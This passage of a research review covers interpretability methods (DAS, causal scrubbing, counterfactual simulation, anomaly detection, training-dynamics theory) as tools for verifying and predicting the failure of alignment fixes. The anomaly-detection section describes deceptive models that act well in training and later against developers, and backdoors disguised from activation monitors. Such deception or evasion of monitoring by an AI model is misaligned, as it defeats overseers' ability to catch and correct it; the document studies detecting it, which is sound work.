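Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that classified whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. Their high-level model computed whether the objects in each pair were equal and then compared the two results. The best subspaces reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. These scores come from the data used for the search, so they show how well a model can be made to fit more than how well it generalises.

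### Probes and causal scrubbing

Probes are easier to use, but they don't test whether a network follows a causal model. According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model may not use the information a probe can decode.

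A probe can read information from a hidden value that has no effect on the network's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. A probe could read x perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ doesn't change the output because its weight is zero. An interchange intervention on h₁ would reveal this. Similarly, a probe for harmful requests could keep working after further training had disconnected whatever it reads from the decision to refuse.

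Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is much closer to DAS. Researchers state a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. They then replace activations with those from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. In the price example, they could take L from the question of whether an item costing 15 falls between 8 and 12, where L is also true, and take the supposedly irrelevant parts from random questions. The answer to the original question should still be yes. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the replacements.

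Causal scrubbing checks that supposedly harmless replacements are harmless, while an interchange intervention checks that a replacement has one particular effect. Scrubbing tests the claim that nothing else matters more directly, since it disturbs everything the hypothesis leaves out. But it needs a complete hypothesis upfront, including where each variable is in the network, whereas DAS can search for the location. Geiger and colleagues regard both as forms of causal abstraction analysis.

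### Four explanations of one language model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Meta's LLaMA, as it answered questions about prices. They extended DAS to also learn how many dimensions each variable needed. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. They compared four high-level models, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

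| Intermediate variables in the high-level model | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The two bounds, stored together as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| The mid-point between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The last column is important because an IIA of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks. Random directions score about 0.60 on the same test, since many of its swaps aren't supposed to change the answer. The two explanations based on boundary checks beat their baselines by 0.36 or more, and the other two by only 0.10 to 0.12.

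The result also held when the questions changed. A subspace found using only the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. For the model with two boundary checks, adding irrelevant text before the question lowered the highest IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83, as did asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

The same causal model scored 0.71 on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues think that Alpaca probably used the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly missed the right output. If so, a network can follow the right causal model and still give the wrong answer, so verifying the mechanism is not enough to show that a fix will work.

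### Maps that can fit anything

DAS looks for variables along linear directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network might encode a variable non-linearly. An obvious improvement would be to let the search use any reversible map between activations and variables.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this makes the method uninformative. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network solves the task, and that it has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. Under these conditions, a map with perfect IIA exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, a flexible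 enough map can identify each input from its activation, run the algorithm itself, and then choose an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem. They used Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task. Those scores can't be evidence of how the models solve the task, because the models don't solve it.

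This objection has partial answers. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues themselves compare it to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The scores of linear maps also behaved more sensibly, rising during training roughly as the largest model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

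Linear maps can also give misleadingly high scores. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise the IIA of a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. When Wu and colleagues searched an untrained version of LLaMA, they got scores as high as 69%, about what always predicting the most common answer would give. Their robustness checks showed that these scores were misleading, because the untrained model's IIA fell to 0% on all of them.

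### Subspace illusions

Makelov and colleagues raise a problem that affects even a single straight direction. In their toy network, an input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we replace the first run's component along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally with the second run's, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been changed to 5.

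But the network normally sends x through h₃, which still holds 1. The value h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output, and h₂ can affect the output but is zero on all ordinary inputs. The swap along the mixed direction uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which creates a path that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. This could mislead a developer who monitors the mixed direction, because further training could stop h₃ from carrying x, which would break the output without changing the reading along that direction.

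The researchers found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. DAS found a direction inside one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping along it cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, although swapping the whole layer slightly increased that preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer's activations have no influence on its output, so the direction DAS finds can include a lot of variation that normally has no effect. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect shrank to 13.5%. When they ran the same check on a direction in the running vector, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and other tests also supported that direction as the real one.

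Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it would reject them too. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions.

In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues partly concede the point about definitions. Rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the toy example can't show which is real. In GPT-2, a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components, which seems much less natural. The suspicious direction also changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running vector, so anyone who insisted on a high IIA would have rejected it. Makelov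 and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with effects this size would together change the answer. That is reasonable, but it makes the illusion a greater danger for researchers who accept partial effects as evidence.

### More than one explanation

Even without an illusion, a perfect score doesn't single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that many algorithms can align with the same network, according to Sutter and colleagues' summary. Wu and colleagues had already written that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

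Sometimes this is harmless. In Alpaca, the explanation with one boundary check is a less detailed version of the explanation with two, and both can be true.

Geiger and colleagues got a more worrying result when they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search split this subspace into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the network was apparently storing the words and not the relation between them. Without that search, they would have concluded that the network represents the relation. The same check on their equality network scored about 0.5, no better than chance, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

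The difference could matter a great deal for a fix. A network that represents the relation and one that has memorised pairs of words could both pass every swap in the original test, but the second might fail on new words that the first could handle. Researchers can tell such explanations apart only by finding an experiment for which each predicts a different result.

### How much a high score covers

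A high IIA is stronger evidence when researchers had less freedom in searching for it. In Alpaca, DAS adjusted a rotation containing 16.8 million numbers, more than enough to fit accidental patterns in the data. Researchers can limit this freedom by choosing the high-level model and the type of map in advance, keeping the map linear unless they have evidence for another encoding, and using a small subspace (Alpaca's variables each needed only 5 to 10% of the available dimensions). They should then rely on the score for names, numbers and wording not used in the search, and compare it with scores from an untrained network and from random directions. For a direction inside an MLP layer, they should also check that the effect remains after removing the dimensions that have no influence.

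None of this shows that the result holds on untested inputs. Causal abstraction requires agreement on every input, but IIA is an average over a sample. Wu and colleagues limited their main test to brackets between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many errors on others, so their scores don't measure how it handles a bracket one dollar wide. In the example with 92 matches out of 100, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.85 to 0.96, but it applies only to questions drawn in the same way. The eight misses could be scattered at random or include every question with a price in lira. The average would be the same in both cases, but someone looking for a way past a fix needs only one kind of input on which it fails.

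Huang and colleagues have tested experimentally whether a mechanism verified on familiar inputs helps to predict answers on unfamiliar ones. A more basic difficulty for developers of alignment fixes is that every task described here has a correct answer that a short rule can give. To verify a fix for harmful requests in this way, they would first have to write down a causal model of when the system should refuse, and a network could match that model perfectly even if the model left out a kind of harm.

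## Does a verified causal model predict failure on new inputs?

A verified causal model describes how a network gets familiar questions right. Huang and colleagues tested whether they could identify wrong answers to unfamiliar questions by checking whether the network was still using the same mechanism. In most of their tests, this worked better than using the network's own confidence. The evidence is weakest for the task that most resembles an alignment fix.

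### Five tasks, ten shifts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks for which other researchers had already proposed at least a partial causal model:

- PriceTag asks whether a price lies between two bounds.
- Indirect object identification (IOI) asks for the name that appears only once in a passage such as "Ana and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to".
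- RAVEL asks which country a city is in.
- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP tells the model to pretend that it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, then shows it a passage from one of them and asks which book it comes from.

Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that left the right answer the same. For example, they replaced the names in IOI with those of ancient Chinese poets, and added a fifth option to the MMLU questions that read "The correct answer is A". They deliberately picked changes that they already knew made the model less accurate, so the methods only had to identify the wrong answers. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

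The existing methods were confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, averaged over either the first few tokens or the tokens that state the answer. A correctness probe is trained on activations from right and wrong answers, often taken at the last token of the prompt.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation needs a verified set, meaning familiar questions that the network is known to answer correctly. Researchers use pairs of these questions to find the subspace that holds a causal variable V, as in the previous section. In IOI, V records whether the answer is the first or the second name. They can then check the network's answer to a new question:

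1. Run the network on the new question. Record its answer and the part of the activation that should hold V.
2. Infer from that answer what V should be. If the network chose the second name, V should be "second".
3. Copy the recorded part of the activation into the network's runs on k questions from the verified set, leaving the rest of each run's activation as it was.
4. Use the high-level model to predict the new answer to each of the k questions. For the sentence about Ana and Ben, the answer should change to Ben.
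5. Count how many of the k runs give the predicted answer.

The score is

score(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ 1[answerⱼ = predicted answerⱼ]

where the bracket is worth 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 18 of 20 runs match, the score is 0.90, and the network probably reached its original answer through V. If only 9 match, the answer probably came about in some other way and is less trustworthy. Averaging over many verified questions matters because the rest of the activation also affects the answer, and its influence differs from question to question. A second version of the method uses the probabilities of the first few tokens, so researchers don't have to write rules for extracting the answer from the text.

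Scoring an answer this way doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it assumes that an answer reached by the usual mechanism is usually right. It also takes k extra runs of the network for every question.

Value probing takes less computation. Researchers train a linear classifier on the verified set to read V from its subspace, and the score for a new question is the probability of the most likely value:

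score(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

If the activation lies halfway between "first" and "second", the score is about 0.5, which counts as a warning. Huang and colleagues suggest that an activation far from the familiar ones may also get a low score, but a linear classifier can give a very high score to a point far from its training data if the point is clearly on one side of the boundary. Value probing usually predicted errors less well than counterfactual simulation, and it scored only 0.611 on the Chinese names.

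### Results on shifted inputs

The causal methods offered little advantage on familiar questions. A probe at the prompt's last token reached an AUC-ROC of 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.940 on UnlearnHP, while counterfactual simulation reached 0.907 and 0.919.

The methods ranked differently on shifted inputs. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten shifted settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The table shows six of the ten settings.

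| Shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, template in Japanese | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
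| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased question | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, scoring 0.997, while confidence in the first tokens scored 0.767. A good result on familiar inputs can be misleading. The PriceTag probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when only the currency symbol changed.

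A further experiment with RAVEL varied how harmful the shift was. Before asking about a city, the researchers showed the model two example cities from another country. With Vietnamese examples, accuracy hardly changed, and the best confidence score performed as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the best confidence score's performance dropped to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. The causal method helped most when the model made the most mistakes.

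All the results on shifted inputs come from one fairly small model. Huang and colleagues also tested a 13-billion-parameter model on the familiar version of RAVEL, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and the best confidence score was 0.649. They didn't run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because that would have taken too much computation.

### Pretending not to know Harry Potter

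UnlearnHP is the closest of the five tasks to an alignment fix. The "unlearning" is only an instruction in the prompt, so the result may not carry over to fixes that change a model's weights. The causal variable is whether the model will refuse, and a failure is an answer that reveals the book or its author anyway.

Counterfactual simulation was not clearly the better predictor here. When the passages grew from at most 64 words to 128, confidence in the answer tokens predicted better, scoring 0.931. When the question was rephrased to include an instruction to begin the answer with "Book:", counterfactual simulation scored 0.772 and confidence in the first tokens scored 0.739. That difference is smaller than counterfactual simulation's standard deviation of 0.056 across repeated splits of the data, and the version of counterfactual simulation based on first tokens scored only 0.655.

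Still, a developer couldn't have relied on confidence either. The answer-token score worked well on longer passages but fell to 0.491 on the rephrased question, no better than guessing, and the developer couldn't have detected the drop from the score alone.

Because failures are rare, even the highest-scoring detector, at 0.772, would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. The model failed on only 8% of the rephrased questions. A detector with that score might catch 70% of failures while also flagging 30% of the answers that were fine. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would flag 56 failures and 276 answers that were fine, so only about 17% of its alarms would be correct.

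A developer could use a much simpler method: search every answer for the books' titles and their author's name, and block the matches. Huang and colleagues used the same search to label the failures, then checked the matches by hand. Similarly, a few lines of code can work out the right answers in PriceTag and IOI. A detector that looks inside the network is more useful when a failure is hard to recognise from the answer, as with medical advice that sounds sensible but is wrong, but researchers are least likely to have a complete causal model in those cases.

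### Why exam questions gain least

The causal models for PriceTag and IOI cover every step from the question to the answer. If the network computes the variables correctly and uses them in the usual way, it is unlikely to give a wrong answer.

MMLU is different because researchers know only the mechanism that its questions share, which is how the network selects one of several options. They do not know how it works out a point of international law or an exercise in algebra. If the network has learned a false fact, it can select the wrong option by the usual mechanism, and counterfactual simulation will detect nothing unusual. On familiar MMLU questions, the method scored 0.785, below the 0.810 of a plain confidence score. With the misleading fifth option, it scored slightly higher than the confidence score, perhaps because the extra option interferes with the selection mechanism, which the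 causal model does cover.

Confidence scores are also easier to compute on MMLU, because the answer is a single letter and its probability is simple to read off. In PriceTag the model writes free text, and there is no standard way to add up the probabilities of all the sentences that mean "yes".

A fix for harmful requests is likely to resemble MMLU more than IOI. Researchers may find the variable that controls whether a model refuses without knowing how the model decides that a request is harmful. Checking the refusal variable could then miss every request the model misjudged at an earlier step.

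### High interchange accuracy, poor prediction

Huang and colleagues found that, on familiar inputs, subspaces with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted errors better, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, so developers can't trust a causal model's warnings on the basis of a high IIA alone.

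This is probably because the network computes these early variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. In PriceTag, for example, it might correctly compute that a price is above the lower bound, then use that result incorrectly in a later layer. The variable would still have a strong causal effect, so swapping it would change the answer as predicted. But the variable would look the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. To detect an error, developers have to monitor the network at or after the point where the error arises.

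Huang and colleagues suggest that when two subspaces have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts errors better. They appear to have chosen their own layers partly in this way. This choice requires some examples of wrong answers, which a developer may not have before a new fix first fails. That requirement weakens one of the method's main advantages, which is that the scoring itself needs no such examples.

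Later work on computer code also found that IIA does not always indicate how well a subspace predicts errors. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested whether a language model's hidden states predict when it will misjudge the correctness of a program. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the subspace found by Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) predicted errors best when the language changed, with an AUC-ROC about 0.04 above the best non-causal method. At the chosen layer it scored 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for random subspaces. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, no method was significantly better than the others. In two of that model's layers, IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64, but the subspaces found there predicted errors better than random ones.

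This is a partial replication at best. The gain was small and appeared in only one of two models, and predictions did not transfer reliably between benchmarks. Most of the gain came from recognising problems on which the judge was unreliable, so the probe may have been measuring problem difficulty more than a breakdown in the mechanism.

*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) tested a related signal that requires no causal model of the task, namely how large an internal intervention must be to change the model's answer. Wrong answers were easier to change than right ones, but the difference was modest. The AUC-ROC was about 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and as low as 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Neither of these 2026 studies tested refusal, sycophancy or deception, so they don't fill the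 gap that UnlearnHP leaves.

### From flagged answers to forecasts

Counterfactual simulation flags answers one at a time, after the network has produced them. It can therefore help block a bad answer, but not help decide whether to release a fix.

A developer could try to use this method for advance warning by collecting the kinds of inputs users are likely to send and scoring the model's answers, without needing to know the correct ones. The developer would then record a predicted failure rate for each kind of input and later check it against labelled results. This would work only if a given score meant roughly the same risk of failure in every setting. AUC-ROC doesn't measure that, since it depends only on how well a method ranks answers within one setting.

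The developer would also have to think of the right kinds of input. Lee and colleagues propose using predictions from a model's internals to design harder tests for that model. In IOI, researchers might search for types of name that leave the position variable close to the boundary between "first" and "second". A prediction that the model will make mistakes on those names would count as an advance warning.

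*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition that asks for nearly this kind of forecast. Entrants get an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. The final test problems are private, so entrants can't fit their methods to them in advance. In trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were wide, at 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points. Neither method used a verified causal model, and it would be hard to write one for olympiad mathematics.

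*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer to forecasting a whole model's behavior, although in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained a set of models to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or the brackets are properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. The researchers could often predict which rule a model would apply to new strings by examining only its internals on familiar ones. Models with a certain type of attention head usually applied the nesting rule.

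In one version of the experiment, ablating these structures did not change how the models treated new strings, so the structures predicted the rule without carrying it out. This complicates Huang and colleagues' argument that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. A non-causal sign can evidently be informative across models trained in the same way. It is a riskier guide to whether a fix will hold, because fine-tuning could change the rule and leave the sign in place.

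*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses refusal to illustrate the limits of causal evidence. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, researchers can conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. Predicting what will happen with new jailbreaks requires evidence from several kinds of distribution shift, including some that weren't used to find the activation.

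### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Writing a causal model for every behaviour may be impractical. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do without one by flagging any output that the network produces for an unusual internal reason, even if nobody understands the reason.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the security cameras will show. In a set of trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, the system might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The plan is to find the explanation for the prediction in the trusted cases, then test whether it still accounts for the prediction in the new one. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, this method looks for unusual processing, which even a normal-looking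 input can trigger.

ARC hoped the method would also catch a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training and later acts against its developers. ARC admitted that it had no adequate definition of an explanation and that finding explanations might be impossible.

Even with a good definition, it is hard to say what should count as unusual. If a thief used an unfamiliar drill and a guard stopped him in an unfamiliar way, a strict detector would raise an alarm even though nobody had tampered with the cameras. A lenient detector might miss a deceptive model. Such a model could behave well only while that serves its goals, so the same explanation would cover both its good behaviour and its betrayal.

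Experiments have avoided this difficulty by planting the anomaly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions. It summarised the probe outputs for those questions by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scored a new example x by its Mahalanobis distance,

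√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

which is large when x differs from the trusted examples in ways that they rarely differ from one another.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports in its *mad research update* that a simple detector of this kind got an average AUC-ROC of 0.95. But the detector may have been responding to the name in the prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and used different names in the trusted and test sets. Detection became harder on nearly every task. Mahalanobis distance on activations gave an average AUC-ROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

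The averages don't show how much results varied between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were close to perfect for both models. On questions about city populations, the best reached 0.987 for Mistral but only 0.581 for Llama. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama had learned the faulty rules less strongly. Still, a developer would need to know beforehand whether a detector works for a particular model and behaviour, and these results give no dependable way to tell.

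The more mechanistic detectors were no better. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer and looked for unusual patterns of contributions. With the same distance measure, this method scored 0.827 for Mistral and 0.639 for Llama. The results may differ from those of Huang and colleagues because this method lacks a causal model. A detector that tracks the effects of every head can't distinguish the ones that matter for the task. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on the one that had reliably detected sleeper agents, but it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

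A newer method gets much better results on planted flaws. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how each change affects its loss on trusted examples and on a new input. If the network handles both the same way, the losses should rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that the network uses a different mechanism for the new input. The method scored above 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. It also worked on models built to disguise the backdoor in their activations.

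Keenan and colleagues explain this by arguing that a hidden mechanism must rely on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would expose it. That is plausible for a deliberately inserted backdoor. But a fix that fails on a rephrased question may use the same weights as when it works, in which case the correlation could stay high. Their evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary and comes mainly from image classifiers.

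All these detectors are also given the input that causes the failure. ARC expected detection in this setting to be radically easier than finding a backdoor before anyone has triggered it. It expected the latter task, which a developer faces when deciding whether to release a fix, to be very difficult.

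## Can a model of training dynamics say when a fix will come undone?

A network that passes every check can still fail after its next round of fine-tuning. In principle, a developer could use a theory of training dynamics to predict how much further training a fix will survive. So far, researchers can explain why fixes fail much better than they can predict when. Their best forecasts come from engineered experiments on small models. These forecasts are about reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring system.

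### Grokking

In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early, does poorly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, produced grokking by training a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

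The group worked out how the finished network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It then scores every candidate answer c with terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number that sets the frequency w. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines at different frequencies disagree and partly cancel out. The network relied on five frequencies. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

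Knowing the five frequencies allowed the group to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain, and excluded loss is its error without them. As the network comes to rely on the clock method, restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises. Both were already moving steadily before test accuracy jumped. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first memorised the training pairs, then built the clock circuit, and finally weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The jump came in this final phase, when the clock circuit was already in place.

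Someone watching these measures could have anticipated the jump, but only by knowing which five frequencies to track, and that knowledge came from reverse-engineering the fully trained network. To build a similar measure for a failing fix, a developer would first need a model in which the fix had already failed.

### Competing circuits

A theory that explains grokking should also predict when it will reverse. Varma and colleagues proposed one in 2023, in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete under weight decay. Both can fit the training data, and weight decay favours whichever does so with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as training examples are added, while the general circuit needs weights of about the same size however many there are. The general circuit should therefore dominate above some critical number of examples, and the memorising circuit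 below it.

This theory implied two effects that nobody had yet observed. If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a dataset below the critical size, it should lose its ability to generalise, which the group called ungrokking. A new network trained on a dataset near the critical size should generalise only partially, which is called semi-grokking. Experiments confirmed both predictions, as Barez and colleagues recount.

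Ungrokking looks a lot like a fix that comes undone. The network still gets its training examples right while its behaviour on other inputs gets worse, so training metrics don't reveal the problem. The theory also predicted the condition under which this happens. However, language models train on far more data and make far fewer passes over it, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to large-scale pretraining. To apply the theory to a safety fix, a developer would have to know how efficient the safe and unsafe solutions each are in a large model, and the size of the weights may not be the right measure of efficiency there.

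### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes a similar trade-off in more general terms. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how complex a solution is, based on the weights around it. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

For example, in a network with a single weight w and loss w², the width of the qualifying region is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is instead w⁴, it is flatter around its minimum and λ is 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller shrinks the first region to a quarter of its width and the second only to half. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well.

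A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible weight settings according to how well they explain the data. Given n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example and the logarithm is natural. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows faster than log n, accuracy matters more as the data accumulates.

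In an invented case, solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, while solution B is less accurate but simpler, with a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 20.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,041 | 816 | B |
| 182,000 | 2,426 | 2,426 | Neither |
| 500,000 | 5,656 | 6,262 | A |

The learner prefers A only above about 182,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds between the solutions grow exponentially with the difference in free energy. Over about 5,400 examples centred on the crossover, the odds shift from roughly 150 to 1 in favour of B to roughly 150 to 1 in favour of A. If B were the repaired behaviour and A the relapse, a developer could use this calculation to work out how much more data the model could be trained on before the fix failed.

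But the formula describes a Bayesian posterior, and whether it applies to real training is contested. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point rather than weighing all possible solutions, so it may never reach the solution the formula predicts if no downhill route leads there. The result also depends on the step size and on when the developer stops training, neither of which appears in the formula. Random noise in training may make gradient descent behave somewhat like Bayesian sampling, but how closely is an open question.

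The evidence from language models is suggestive. Barez and colleagues report that changes in estimates of λ coincide with known events in training, such as the formation of particular attention heads. In these studies, researchers matched the changes to the events after training finished. Nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

### Why safety training reverts

The most direct theory of why alignment fixes are undone is that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, calls this tendency elasticity. The theory treats training as compression, because a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. Pretraining data vastly outweighs alignment data, so when new training makes the model fit some earlier data less well, overall compression suffers least if the loss falls on the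 alignment data.

Ji and colleagues tested one consequence on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They compared forward alignment, which trains a model towards the desired behaviour, with inverse alignment, which trains it back towards an earlier state. Training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all three models and on all three datasets, so returning to the earlier state was easier.

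A second, more surprising consequence is that more deeply aligned models revert faster because they have moved further from their stable state, according to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). In the experiments, models trained on more good examples performed better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones.

A model whose safety declines faster does not necessarily fail earlier. Suppose one model gives safe answers 95% of the time and another 75%, and further training moves both towards 55%, halving the remaining distance every 100 steps. After 100 steps, the models are at 75% and 65%. The first has lost twice as many points as the second, but it is still safer. More safety training would backfire only if the model that received more of it fell below the other. A developer can use elasticity to predict which way a model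 will drift, but would also need the rate of drift and the final level to predict when the fix will fail.

Reversion also depends on the data used in the further training. *Continual Safety Alignment* argues that the examples most likely to cause it are those with high gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the target answers in the fine-tuning data. Two customers who fine-tune the same model on equal amounts of data could therefore see quite different amounts of reversion.

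Reversion to the pretrained model seems to explain only a small part of emergent misalignment. If narrow fine-tuning only uncovered the pretrained model, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should do badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question and found average correlations of about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9% of the variation. The typical scores usually differed as well. Pretrained models don't follow instructions well, so the researchers had to word the questions differently for them, which may have weakened the correlation.

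### Broad solutions and overlapping directions

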